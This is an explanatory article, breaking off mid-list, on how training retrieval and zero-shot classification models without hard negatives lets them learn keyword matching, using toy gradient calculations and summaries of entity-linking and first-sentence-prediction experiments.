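# Hard Negatives and Keyword Matching: How Missing Counterexamples Teach Models Shortcuts

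## Positive and negative examples, and what keyword matching is

Search engines, text classifiers and programs that match captions to pictures often learn by comparison. During training, the model receives an input with a right answer and some wrong ones, and an algorithm adjusts the model until the right answer scores highest. The wrong answers determine how much the model has to learn to succeed. A hard negative is a wrong answer that resembles the right one. Without hard negatives, a model can often succeed in training by keyword matching, which means choosing an answer because it shares words with the input, regardless of what those words mean together. Researchers also call this lexical overlap.

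Suppose someone types "how to stop a dog from barking" into a search engine. If we ignore small words such as "how" and "from", and treat "barks" and "barking" as forms of "bark", the keywords are stop, dog and bark. The table shows four invented passages and how often those keywords occur in each.

| Passage | Keywords | Kind of example |
|---|---|---|
| A dog that barks for attention will usually stop once its owner ignores the noise and rewards quiet. | 3 | Positive |
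| The ferry to the islands leaves twice a day in summer and once in winter. | 0 | Random negative |
| Dogwood, or dog tree, has thin bark. To stop the bark from splitting, wrap the trunk in winter. | 4 | Hard negative |
| Puppies yap less when they get long walks and a treat for staying calm. | 0 | Hard positive |

The first passage contains three keywords and the ferry timetable contains none, so counting keywords separates them. A model trained only on pairs like this one could count keywords and never make a mistake during training. The same rule fails on the dogwood passage, which is about tree care but contains four keywords, one more than the passage about dog training.

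Real search models make errors of this sort. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested models that turn each query and passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, and rank passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's. For a query about who publishes the game Assassin's Creed Unity, one passage repeated the game's title three times without naming the publisher, while the other named the publisher among sentences about a Nigerian town. On pairs built like this, the models preferred the passage with the answer less than 10% of the time. The misleading passages were also shorter and opened with the title, so word matching is only one of several weaknesses reflected in that figure.

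### The basic terms

A positive is a correct answer for the given input. A random negative is a wrong answer picked by chance, and it usually has nothing in common with the input.

The literature defines hard negatives in two ways. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a report on models that search images of pages, defines them as wrong examples with high semantic or lexical similarity to the query. In *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation*, Zhang and Stratos (2021) define them as the incorrect examples that the current model ranks highest. The dogwood passage resembles the query regardless of the model, but it meets Zhang and Stratos's definition only for a model that still relies on keywords. A passage can also resemble the query in topic without sharing any of its keywords, as one on teaching puppies to walk on a lead does. Keyword matching correctly rejects that passage,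 so training on it does nothing to discourage keyword matching.

A hard positive is a right answer that looks different from the input or from the usual right answer, like the passage about yapping puppies. The term comes up most in work on images. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) starts from the caption "cutting board next to pan". Changing "next to" to "far from" makes the caption wrong and gives a hard negative, while changing it to "near" keeps the caption right and gives a hard positive.

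A false negative is a correct answer that the training data label as wrong. Suppose the collection also holds the sentence "Dogs stop barking sooner when nobody shouts at them", but nobody has marked it as relevant. A program that looks for wrong passages resembling the query will very likely select it, and training will then push a good answer down the ranking. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, trace the problem to sparse labelling. For MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages, human assessors looked at a few passages per query and marked the relevant ones, and developers have since treated all the others as wrong. When Thakur and colleagues had language models recheck the hard negatives, the models found at least one false negative for more than half of the MS MARCO training queries.

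Keyword matching is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but fails in cases where the intended rule would still work. A counterexample is a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) calls these "minority examples", since ordinary datasets tend to contain few of them. The dogwood passage and the passage about yapping puppies are both counterexamples to keyword matching, which would score the puppy passage the same as the ferry timetable.

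### The contrastive loss

To train on such examples, a developer needs a number that says how badly the model has done, which the algorithm can then reduce. The usual choice is a contrastive loss, an objective that raises the score of the positive relative to the scores of the negatives. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, give the standard softmax form, also known as InfoNCE:

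$$L(q, p^+, S) = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(E_q(q), E_p(p^+))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{p \in S} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(E_q(q), E_p(p))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $q$ is the query, $p^+$ is its positive, and $S$ is the set of candidates, which contains the positive and its negatives. The encoders $E_q$ and $E_p$ turn the query and a passage into embeddings. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how alike two embeddings are, often by the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 to 1. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how much a difference in similarity counts. The exponential $\exp$ makes every score positive and stretches the gaps between them. The fraction is therefore the positive's share of the total, between 0 and 1. Its negative logarithm is the loss, which is close to 0 when the share is close to 1 and grows as the share shrinks.

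Suppose we use the keyword counts from the table as similarities and set $\tau$ to 1. With the ferry passage as the only negative, the positive's share is $e^3/(e^3+e^0)$, or about 95%. The loss is only 0.05, so a model that just counts words has almost nothing left to correct. Adding the dogwood passage, which scores 4, lowers the share to about 27% and raises the loss to 1.33. A temperature of 0.5 widens the gap, with a loss of 0.002 without the dogwood passage and 2.13 with it. Developers often set the temperature much lower. *Giga-Embeddings* (Kolodin, Krasnoperov and colleagues, 2026) used 0.02, at which a lead of 0.1 in cosine similarity multiplies a candidate's weight in the sum by about 148.

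A wrong answer outside $S$ has no effect on the loss. In principle, $S$ could contain every passage in the collection, and then nobody would have to choose negatives. But Zhang and Stratos explain that calculating the sum in the denominator at every step would then take too much computation, so developers use a sample. Zhang and Stratos define random negatives as samples from a distribution that doesn't depend on the input, and hard negatives as samples from one that depends on both the input and its right answer.

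### Where negatives come from

The easiest source of negatives is the batch, the group of training examples that the model processes in one step. Each query uses the positives of the other queries in its batch as negatives, which adds almost no computation because the model has already computed their embeddings. If the dog query shares a batch with questions about ferries, mortgages and volcanoes, the passages answering those questions become its negatives. Developers can also draw passages at random from the whole collection, and most of these are also unrelated to the query. Training on random negatives alone soon becomes trivial, according to *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025), because an unrelated passage's similarity to the query quickly falls so low that the passage stops contributing to training.

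In-batch negatives can be false negatives too. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's current version of the loss, in which the denominator contains the positive, one hard negative if the data include one, and the positives of the other examples in the batch. A masking term removes another example's positive from the denominator if that example has the same query or positive as the current one. This matters most in classification, where there are few labels. If two reviews in a batch are both labelled "favourable", then without the mask the loss would count that correct label as a wrong answer for each review.

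Harder negatives take more effort. The most common method is mining, in which a developer runs the query through an existing search engine and keeps highly ranked passages that nobody has marked as relevant. The engine may be a keyword ranker such as BM25, which scores passages by the query words they contain, or an embedding model. The other option is to write the negatives, now usually with a language model. In *DIVER*, which describes a search system for questions that take some reasoning, Sun, Long and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to write passages that reuse a few words of the query but have no deeper connection with it. In their example, an acceptable hard negative for the query "How to grow roses" might discuss rose-coloured lipstick or the Wars of the Roses.

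Many current recipes combine these sources. Kolodin and colleagues began with in-batch negatives in batches of 16,384 examples. They then turned off the in-batch negatives and gave each query one positive and seven negatives of its own. For the search task, they mined those negatives from a fixed range of ranks in the search results.

### Why an ordinary test set hides the shortcut

Developers normally check a model by shuffling their data, training on most of it and testing on the rest. Shuffling makes the two parts resemble each other, so the test cannot expose a shortcut. If no passage in the data is like the dogwood passage, keyword matching and real understanding give the same answer to every test question. A larger test set doesn't help, because the additional questions come from the same source. If 2% of the questions do contain such passages, a pure keyword matcher still scores about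 98%, and its failures look like ordinary noise. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, points out that the shortcut is equally present on both sides of the usual 80/20 split.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could have told them apart by shape, location or the number of white pixels. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects changed corners, so it had learned location.

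The same thing happens with real data and much larger models. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a popular fake-news dataset whose genuine articles all come from one news agency and whose fake ones come from other outlets. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, reached an F1 score of 0.9995 on held-out articles, where 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.689 on topics absent from its training data, even after Verma restored the original balance of real and fake articles. On a separately built collection of political claims, none of his models did better than always giving the most common answer. The shortcut here was mostly house style, but the held-out score failed to reveal it for the same reason.

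Without counterexamples, the training data leaves open which rule a model will learn. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words but do not follow from each other. Accuracy on those pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, so even the best version got about a third of them wrong. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this condition underspecification, where training can produce many models with equal held-out scores and something as arbitrary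 as the random seed determines which one the developer gets.

Testing on a different dataset helps only if the new dataset lacks the old shortcut. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) ranks question-answering models by their scores on five outside datasets and by their reliance on known shortcuts, including keyword matching. The rankings from two of the five datasets agreed with the shortcut ranking far less than the ranking from an ordinary held-out test did. The paper measures reliance more directly, by dividing the test questions into those the shortcut answers correctly and those it doesn't, then comparing the model's accuracy on the two groups. This method requires knowing the shortcut beforehand and having enough counterexamples for the second group.

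Shortcuts do the most damage when a model has to work outside its training data. The extreme case is a zero-shot test, where the model had no training examples for the task or set of labels. *Zero-Shot Text Classification via Self-Supervised Tuning* (2023) suggests, as a possible reason for its results, that a model trained without hard negatives "may only learn keyword matching instead of semantics". Researchers can test this explanation by training models with no hard negatives, some, and too many, keeping the rest of the training fixed, and comparing the models on unseen tasks.

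## Why random negatives reward keyword matching

A model with two adjustable numbers is enough to show how training without hard negatives could produce a keyword matcher. The model gives each answer option the score

$$s = 3a\,k + b\,m$$

where $k$ is 1 if the option shares the query's keywords and 0 if it doesn't, and $m$ is 1 if the option's meaning fits the query and 0 if it doesn't. The weights $a$ and $b$ start at zero, so before training every option scores the same. The factor of 3 stands for the fact that a model can usually pick up shared words more easily than meaning. Its size is arbitrary, but *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) supports the idea behind it: in vector and image classification, how available a feature is to a network can outweigh how well the feature predicts the answer.

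### Training on unrelated passages

Take the query about barking dogs again. The dog-training passage has both features and the ferry timetable has neither, so the right answer leads by a margin of $M = 3a + b$. With one negative and a temperature of 1, the contrastive loss reduces to $\log(1 + e^{-M})$. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves the weights a small step downhill. With a step size of $\eta$, the changes are

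$$\Delta a = \frac{3\eta}{1+e^{M}}, \qquad \Delta b = \frac{\eta}{1+e^{M}}$$

The keyword weight always moves three times as far as the meaning weight, so $a = 3b$ throughout training. The same factor of 3 also multiplies $a$ in the score, so keywords contribute $3a = 9b$ and meaning contributes only $b$. When the margin reaches 5, the loss is down to 0.007 and training has almost stopped. At that point $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$, so 4.5 of the 5 points come from keywords.

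This model gives the passage about yapping puppies, which is right but shares no keywords, a score of 0.5, and the dogwood passage, which is wrong but shares them all, a score of 4.5. Given a choice between the two, it therefore assigns the right answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{4})$, or 1.8%, and a search engine that sorts by score would always put the wrong passage first.

More training of the same kind makes this worse. The puppy passage trails by $8b$, and $b$ keeps growing, so its probability falls to 0.03% at a margin of 10. Adding more random negatives doesn't help, because each one raises $a$ and $b$ in the same three-to-one ratio.

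### How much each negative counts

A hard negative changes the outcome partly because the loss pushes against it much harder. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, worked out how the push divides among the negatives, and *HALvest-Contrastive* (2024) gives a short derivation. Write $s_p$ for the positive's score, $s_n$ for the score of one negative, and $Z$ for the sum of exponentials in the denominator. The loss is then $-s_p/\tau + \log Z$, and only $\log Z$ depends on $s_n$. Its slope is

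$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_n} = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\exp(s_n/\tau)}{Z} = \frac{P_n}{\tau}$$

where $P_n$ is the probability that the model assigns to that negative. This slope is the negative's gradient weight. The upward push on the positive equals the sum of the downward pushes on all the negatives, so if every negative has a tiny weight, the positive hardly moves either.

In the two-feature model, the ferry passage has a gradient weight of $1/(1+e^{5})$, or 0.0067, at a margin of 5. If the dogwood passage is the negative instead, the margin is only 0.5 and the weight is $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or 0.378, which is about 56 times as large. If both negatives share one denominator, the ratio of their weights is $e^{4.5}$, or about 90.

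The gradient also changes direction. The dog-training passage scores $3a + b$ and the dogwood passage scores $3a$, so the keyword terms cancel and the scores differ by $b$. Changing $a$ therefore cannot lower the loss, and training on this pair can only raise $b$, the weight on meaning.

Wang and Liu tested how much this concentration on hard negatives matters in image models. They replaced the softmax loss with a simple one that pushes equally on all negatives, and the models did much worse. When they applied this loss only to the most similar negatives, performance became competitive again. A triplet loss distributes the push differently, because it requires only that the positive lead the negative by a fixed amount. *HALvest-Contrastive* points out that a negative gets the full push until the positive has that lead and none afterwards.

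Comparing negatives one at a time, however, overstates the influence of a hard negative in a large batch. *Concrete Jungle* (2026), a paper on image-text models, splits the total push into the part from the hard negative and the part from all the easy ones. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, one part can grow only if the other shrinks. At a margin of 5 in the two-feature model, 90 ferry timetables together push as hard as one dogwood passage. In a batch of 16,384, the size Kolodin and colleagues used for their first stage, the unrelated passages would account for 99.5% of the push at that margin, and nearly all of it would still favour keywords. As a simple remedy, *Concrete Jungle* describes adding a constant to the hard negative's similarity before computing the softmax. This raises the hard negative's probability and so its share of the gradient.

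### What a hard negative leaves in place

Suppose training continues on the dogwood pair alone until $b$ reaches 5. The keyword weight $a$ stays at 1.5 because this pair doesn't affect it. In the test between the puppy passage and the dogwood passage, the right answer now scores 5 and the wrong one 4.5. The model gives the right answer a probability of 62%, which is far better than 1.8% but still unreliable. If the ferry pair stays in the training data, it keeps raising $a$ slightly, and the probability ends up only a little above 50%.

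A training pair lowers $a$ only if the wrong option has more keywords than the right one. Pairing the puppy passage with the dogwood passage does this, because the right answer leads by $b - 3a$ and lowering $a$ widens the lead. If $k$ were a count instead of a yes-or-no feature, the original dogwood pair would also lower $a$, because the dogwood passage contains four keywords and the dog-training passage contains three.

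| Training | $a$ | $b$ | Probability of the dog-training passage against the ferry passage | Probability of the puppy passage against the dogwood passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Ferry pair until its margin is 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 99.3% | 1.8% |
| Ferry pair, then dogwood pair until its margin is 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 99.99% | 62% |
| Ferry pair, then puppy and dogwood pair until its margin is 5 | −1.2 | 1.4 | 10% | 99.3% |

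In the last row, only the reversed pair remains in training. The keyword weight turns negative, and the model starts to score a ferry timetable above the dog-training passage. When the ferry pair and the reversed pair appear in equal numbers, their opposing effects on $a$ cancel only when $a$ is zero, and $b$ can then grow without interference.

Real embedding models may discard the keyword feature more readily than the two-feature model does. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the positives and negatives always agree on a feature, any encoder that minimises the loss discards it. The proof assumes infinitely many negatives and evenly distributed features. It also assumes that all embeddings lie on a sphere, where features share limited space, whereas scores in the two-feature model can grow without limit.

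The same trade-off appeared in their experiments on images with a colour, a shape and a texture, each with ten possible values. When the positives were easy to tell from the negatives, the embeddings represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Harder negatives or a lower temperature improved shape and texture at the expense of colour. Across 33 encoders, a lower loss went with fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture, so a low loss did not guarantee a good representation. If keywords behave like colour, training only on keyword-sharing negatives could remove information that a search engine still needs.

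### The same pattern in real networks

An easy feature can crowd out a harder one, even in a network with millions of weights. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains that once a quickly learned feature classifies an example correctly, that example contributes little gradient, so slower features get too little signal to develop. The paper demonstrates this with two classes of points on a plane. When a small shift made the classes separable by a straight line, a network with 500 hidden units used the horizontal coordinate and not the vertical one. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this. The paper's proof covers a simplified case with very wide networks, two classes and two features.

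*Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (Xiong et al., 2020) measured the gradients in a search model first trained on negatives from BM25, the keyword ranker. Both the loss and the gradients stayed close to zero with negatives from the batch, but the gradients were orders of magnitude larger with the highest-scoring wrong passages from the whole collection. Negatives from the batch had no overlap with the 100 wrong passages that the model scored highest, while those from BM25 had a 15% overlap.

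In *LLM2IR*, Yang (2026) turned the language model Mistral into a search model using unlabelled text. Each query was a short slice of a document, and the positive was another slice of the same document. Without hard negatives, the loss fell to zero after the first batch and learning stalled. Yang suggests that the two slices often overlapped, so the model could find the positive by recognising repeated text. The full method adds seven hard negatives per query, all documents that BM25 ranks as similar, which makes repeated words a less reliable clue. Yang gives no benchmark scores for the version without hard negatives, so it is unclear how much performance suffered.

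Researchers disagree about whether random negatives only slow learning down or also change what a model learns. The usual account, which Wischounig and colleagues repeat in their 2026 survey, is that easy negatives give a weak learning signal. Xiong and colleagues likewise analyzed the problem in terms of how fast training converges. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio embeddings, makes the stronger claim that the batch's composition determines which attribute a model learns.

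In the two-feature model, random negatives do train the meaning weight $b$, but more slowly than hard negatives do. Raising $b$ to 5 with random negatives alone would require a margin of 50, which would take more than $10^{19}$ times as many steps to reach as a margin of 5. The keyword weight would by then be 15, and the model would still choose the dogwood passage over the puppy passage. So for any realistic amount of training, the choice of negatives determines which feature the model relies on.

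### Sampling bias

Zhang and Stratos approached the question from another direction. They asked how far the gradient of the sampled loss departs from that of the full loss, which includes every possible label, and called the difference the bias. Their theorem gives it exactly:

$$\nabla J_{\text{full}}(\theta) - \nabla J_{\text{sampled}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x) - \gamma_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(x,y)\Big]$$

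Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is an input, $y$ is a label and $s_\theta$ is the score. The first probability, $p_\theta$, is the probability that the model picks $y$ from all labels. The second, $\gamma_\theta$, is the probability that $y$ enters the sample, as the right answer or as a negative, and that the model then picks it from the sample. If the two are equal for every label, the bias is zero. If $p_\theta$ is large for a wrong label but the sample rarely includes that label, $\gamma_\theta$ is small and training omits most of the correction that the full loss would make.

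Suppose a collection of 1,000 passages contains the dog-training passage, nine like the dogwood passage and 990 like the ferry timetable, and the two-feature model has reached a margin of 5. When the loss is computed over all 1,000, the nine misleading passages together receive 42% of the probability. With seven random negatives per query, there is about a 6% chance that the sample includes any of the nine, and on average they receive about 2% of the probability. The sampled loss therefore pushes their scores down about one eighteenth as hard as the full loss would.

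Hard negatives reduce the bias because the model's own probabilities determine which labels are sampled. Zhang and Stratos proved that if the negatives are drawn independently from the model's distribution, the bias disappears once that distribution matches the true one, which is not generally the case for uniformly random negatives. Zhang and Stratos also showed that choosing the highest-scoring wrong labels produces the largest possible loss, so mining hard negatives means training for the worst case.

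These theorems apply to whatever wrong labels the model currently scores highly, and they don't refer to words. Those labels will share keywords with the input only to the extent that the model relies on keywords.

To check the theory, Zhang and Stratos trained a small network on an artificial problem with 1,000 labels, sampling four negatives at a time. With random negatives, the sampled loss soon fell to zero because the network could easily tell the right label from the sampled negatives. The bias remained, so a developer watching only that loss would have thought the network had solved the problem. With hard negatives, the sampled loss stayed close to the full loss, and the bias vanished as the network improved.

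A repeat of the measurement used a small sample of real data, with 64 mentions of people, places and things and 128 candidate entries. A model trained on the full loss reached 92.19% accuracy, and one trained with random negatives reached 60%. The table gives the size of the bias for each model under three ways of choosing seven negatives.

| Negatives | Bias for the model trained on the full loss | Bias for the model trained with random negatives |
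|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.33 | 166.38 |
| Hard | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Half hard, half random | 1.20 | 0.90 |

The bias is largest for the model trained with random negatives. Under the full loss, that model still needed a large correction, and random negatives supplied little of it.

### Hard negatives in entity linking

The main experiment used entity linking, the task of matching a mention in a text to the right entry in an encyclopedia or database. Logeswaran, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced the dataset, Zeshel, in *Zero-Shot Entity Linking by Reading Entity Descriptions*. They collected pages from 16 fan-written encyclopedias on subjects such as Star Wars and ice hockey, and used the links between pages as labelled mentions. Eight of these "worlds" are for training, four for validation and four for testing. The test worlds share no entries with the training worlds, so a model has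 to read descriptions it did not see in training.

Zhang and Stratos trained four kinds of encoder, each with 63 negatives per mention. The dual encoder turns the mention and the entry into one vector each. The poly-encoder uses several vectors for the mention, and the multi-vector encoder uses several for the entry. The sum-of-max encoder keeps a vector for every word or word piece on both sides, finds the best match for each piece of the mention's text, and adds up the scores of those matches. The table shows recall on the test worlds, the percentage of mentions whose correct entry was among the model's top 64. BM25 scored 69.13.

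| Encoder | Random negatives | Hard negatives | Half hard, half random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 81.80 | 84.87 | 84.16 |
| Poly (16 vectors) | 81.73 | 84.07 | 84.34 |
| Multi-vector (8 vectors) | 82.44 | 84.94 | 84.11 |
| Sum-of-max | 87.62 | 88.68 | 89.62 |

Hard negatives improved every encoder by 1.1 to 3.1 points. Mixing in random negatives changed the results by less than a point in either direction. Having some hard negatives mattered more than their exact share. On the validation worlds, making a quarter of the negatives hard raised the sum-of-max encoder's recall from 92.51 to 94.13, and larger proportions gave between 94.37 and 94.66.

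With only random negatives, replacing the dual encoder with a sum-of-max encoder raised test recall by 5.8 points, nearly twice the dual encoder's gain from hard negatives. A model's architecture therefore also affects how much meaning it captures, even when its negatives are easy.

The benefit was larger on AIDA, a dataset that links mentions to Wikipedia. Zhang and Stratos started from BLINK, an entity linker trained on Wikipedia, and fine-tuned its dual encoder with all 5.9 million Wikipedia entries as candidates. Fine-tuning with random negatives raised accuracy from 80.27% to 82.40%, while fine-tuning with half the negatives hard raised it to 88.01%. The reason may be that a random sample from millions of entries will almost never include another person or place with a similar name. Using two vectors instead of one for each entry added only 0.4 points.

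More recent systems can work without training on the task. For each mention, *LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) used BM25 to find 64 candidate entries by searching for the mention's words, narrowed them to ten with a general-purpose ranking model, and had a reasoning language model choose one. It reached 83.11% on Zeshel, against 77.15% for BLINK. Both scores count only mentions whose correct entry is among the 64 candidates, and because BM25 found those candidates, the wrong ones are mostly keyword matches too. The ranking model on its own chose correctly only 27.15% of the time.

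### Is keyword matching the reason?

Zhang and Stratos hypothesize that string matching, their term for keyword matching, is enough to get the right answer in training when the negatives are random, but not when they are hard. They illustrate this with a passage from the fantasy series The Elder Scrolls, in which the character Mehrunes Dagon is responsible for the destruction of the city of Mournhold. The mention to link is the word "destruction", and the correct entry is "Sack of Mournhold".

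The encoder trained with random negatives ranked the entry for Mehrunes Dagon first, followed by an army, a device, a battlemage, a noble house and an academy. Most of these five share names with the passage, and the correct entry was not in the top 64. The encoder trained with hard negatives ranked the correct entry fourth. Two others in its top six were also violent events, which suggests that its ranking reflected the kind of thing the mention referred to. But it ranked the army and the noble house second and third, so it was still matching names.

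The make-up of the training data makes the hypothesis plausible. The eight training worlds contain about 333,000 entries, of which 27,677 belong to World of Warcraft. If the random negatives come from all eight worlds in proportion, a mention from World of Warcraft will have about five wrong entries from its own world among its 63 negatives. The other 58 or so will come from worlds such as American football and Doctor Who, and the model can usually rule them out by their names alone.

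Zhang and Stratos also counted, by category, the mentions that improved when half of the sum-of-max encoder's negatives were hard. The most frequent category, with 174 mentions, was "Low Overlap", in which the mention and the title of the correct entry have little text in common. The second, with 76, was "Multiple Categories", in which the title is the mention followed by a qualifier, as in "Batman (Lego)". Both should be difficult for a keyword matcher, because a Low Overlap title shares too few words with the mention and a Multiple Categories title is nearly identical to several other candidates.

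This evidence is weaker than it appears because both categories are common. Logeswaran and colleagues put about 59% of all mentions in Low Overlap and 28% in Multiple Categories, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. The ratio among the improved mentions was 2.3 to 1, so by this measure hard negatives helped both categories at similar rates. When Zhang and Stratos compared the dual encoder with sum-of-max, 335 of the improved mentions were in Low Overlap and 41 were in Multiple Categories, or about 8 to 1. By the same measure, the change of encoder helped low-overlap mentions in particular.

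The categories are also an imperfect measure of keyword matching. They are based only on the mention and the entry's title, but the encoders also read the surrounding sentences and the full description. The mention "Destruction" shares no words with the title "Sack of Mournhold", but the passage contains the name Mournhold. A keyword matcher could have used that name, and it failed because other entries matched more of the passage.

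Zhang and Stratos compared random negatives with the ones their model scored highest. The two sets differ in topic, vocabulary and the type of thing they describe. The results show that hard negatives improve entity linking on unseen worlds. Given how the training works, less keyword matching is a likely reason, but the experiment can't separate it from the other possible reasons. A direct test would vary only the number of words the negatives share with the input.

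## The experiment that varied hard negatives for zero-shot text classification

In *Zero-Shot Text Classification via Self-Supervised Tuning*, Chaoqun Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on unlabelled text, whereas Zhang and Stratos trained their entity linkers on labelled mentions. Liu and colleagues varied the number of hard negatives and tested the classifiers on ten tasks not used in training.

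### How first-sentence prediction works

The first sentence of a paragraph often summarises the rest, much as a category label does. Liu and colleagues used this to turn ordinary text into multiple-choice questions:

1. Take a paragraph and remove its first sentence. The rest is the text to classify, and the removed sentence is the positive.
2. Pick a random number from one to nine, and add that many first sentences from other paragraphs as wrong options. Those from the same article are the hard negatives.
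3. Add blank options until there are 20, shuffle them all, and give them letters from A to T.
4. Join the options and the text into one input, and train the model to predict the letter of the positive.

The paper's main example uses a paragraph from the Wikipedia article on Jim Berryman. Without its first sentence, the paragraph begins "He is the former mayor of Adrian".

| Option | Where it comes from | Kind |
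|---|---|---|
| Jim Berryman (born February 17, 1947) is a … | The same paragraph | Positive |
| On January 6, 2012, Berryman … | Another paragraph of the same article | Hard negative |
| Since the late 1960s, Flint has faced several crises. | Another article | Random negative |
| The General Motors Company … | Another article | Random negative |

Liu and colleagues point out that a model can find the positive from the word "Berryman" alone if the other options are about Flint and General Motors. The hard negative also contains that name, so the model needs another way to choose.

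At test time, sentences made from the class names replace the first sentences. For a news item about credit card issuers that may raise their rates, the options are "This text is about politics" and the same sentence with sports, business or technology, and the right answer is business. For most of the sentiment tasks, the options are "It's terrible" and "It's great". The model needs no further training because the input has the same form as in training. If a task has four classes, only the scores for the first four letters count.

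The training set had 5.12 million samples, half from Wikipedia and half from Amazon product reviews. The best model averaged 81.4% on the ten classification tasks, four by topic and six by sentiment. UniMC, an earlier system built on the same pretrained model but trained on labelled data, averaged 78.0%. A model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on each task's training data reached 88.6%.

The choice of positive also affected accuracy. With a smaller model, predicting the first sentence gave an average of 75.9%, the last 73.3%, and a random one 71.2%. Nearly all of the difference was on the topic tasks, where accuracy fell from 67.2% with first sentences to 56.8% with random ones.

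### What happened when the number changed

Liu and colleagues compared 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 hard negatives, once with 2.56 million Wikipedia samples alone and once with 2.56 million review samples added. The reviews never had hard negatives because a review is not part of a longer article.

Accuracy generally rose with more hard negatives. The increase was large with Wikipedia alone and small with the reviews included. The paper plots the accuracies without printing their values, so it doesn't give the exact size of either increase.

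The setting may be the maximum number of hard negatives per sample, with random negatives filling any remaining places. It can't be the exact number in every sample, because some samples have only one wrong option. The paper does not explain how the setting relates to the number of wrong options. The table shows what a maximum would mean if every number of wrong options from one to nine were equally likely and every article had enough paragraphs.

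| Setting | Average hard negatives per sample | Average random negatives per sample | Samples with no random negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 11% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 33% |
| 5 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 56% |
| 7 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 78% |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 100% |

Under this interpretation, the setting changes the share of hard negatives but not the number of options. Most of the increase in hard negatives comes at low values of the setting. Raising it from 0 to 3 adds 2.7 hard negatives per sample, while raising it from 5 to 9 adds only 1.1.

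Many articles would also have too few paragraphs to supply nine hard negatives. Liu and colleagues took at most five paragraphs from each article and got 13.5 million samples from Wikipedia's more than 6.2 million articles, or about 2.2 per article. At that average, more than half of the articles probably had fewer than five usable paragraphs.

Samples may instead have received extra options to make room for the hard negatives, in which case the gain could come partly from having more options.

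Several factors may explain why the effect shrank when the reviews were included. Only half of the samples could then contain hard negatives, and the training set was twice as large, which by itself tended to raise accuracy. The reviews were also good training data. In a separate comparison with 5.12 million samples from each source, reviews alone gave an average of 74.2% and Wikipedia alone gave 72.1%. Both gave 63.4% on the topic tasks. A model trained with only random negatives can therefore do well on unseen tasks if the training text is suitable.

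Reviews may suit it because their first sentences often share no keywords with the rest of the text. In one of the paper's samples, the positive is "Works pretty good" and the text is a complaint about which FM stations a device can reach. Keyword matching can't find that positive even when every negative is random.

### How well the keyword explanation fits

Liu and colleagues offer their keyword explanation for the result with Wikipedia alone, but they did not measure keyword matching. They argue that the same keywords may occur many times in one article. A model could use such keywords to find the right article but not the right paragraph, so they would be enough to reject random negatives but not hard ones.

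One difficulty with this explanation is that the test options contain few keywords to match. "This text is about business" shares none with the item about credit cards, and "It's great" shares none with most favourable reviews. A pure keyword matcher would have to guess most of the time, and guessing averages about 32% across the ten tasks. The graph's accuracy axis is marked from 60% to 75%, so even the Wikipedia model without hard negatives did far better than that. It must have learned more than keyword matching in training, or kept more from its pretraining. A weaker version of the explanation is still plausible, in which keyword matching displaced some of what the model could have learned about meaning.

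First-sentence prediction also doesn't always reward keyword matching. In another of the paper's samples, the text is "She speaks English, French, Hindi and Spanish" and the positive is about a woman named Rawat moving from India to Canada. The two share no keywords, so the model has to connect the languages with the countries, whatever the negatives are. The one hard negative in this sample describes Rawat's job at a Canadian research centre and could introduce the text almost as well as the positive.

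Hard negatives from the same article differ from random ones in more than their keywords, which leaves room for other explanations:

- **Grammar.** The Berryman text begins with "He", which rules out a city and a car company without any keyword matching. The hard negative is about the same man, so it removes this clue as well.
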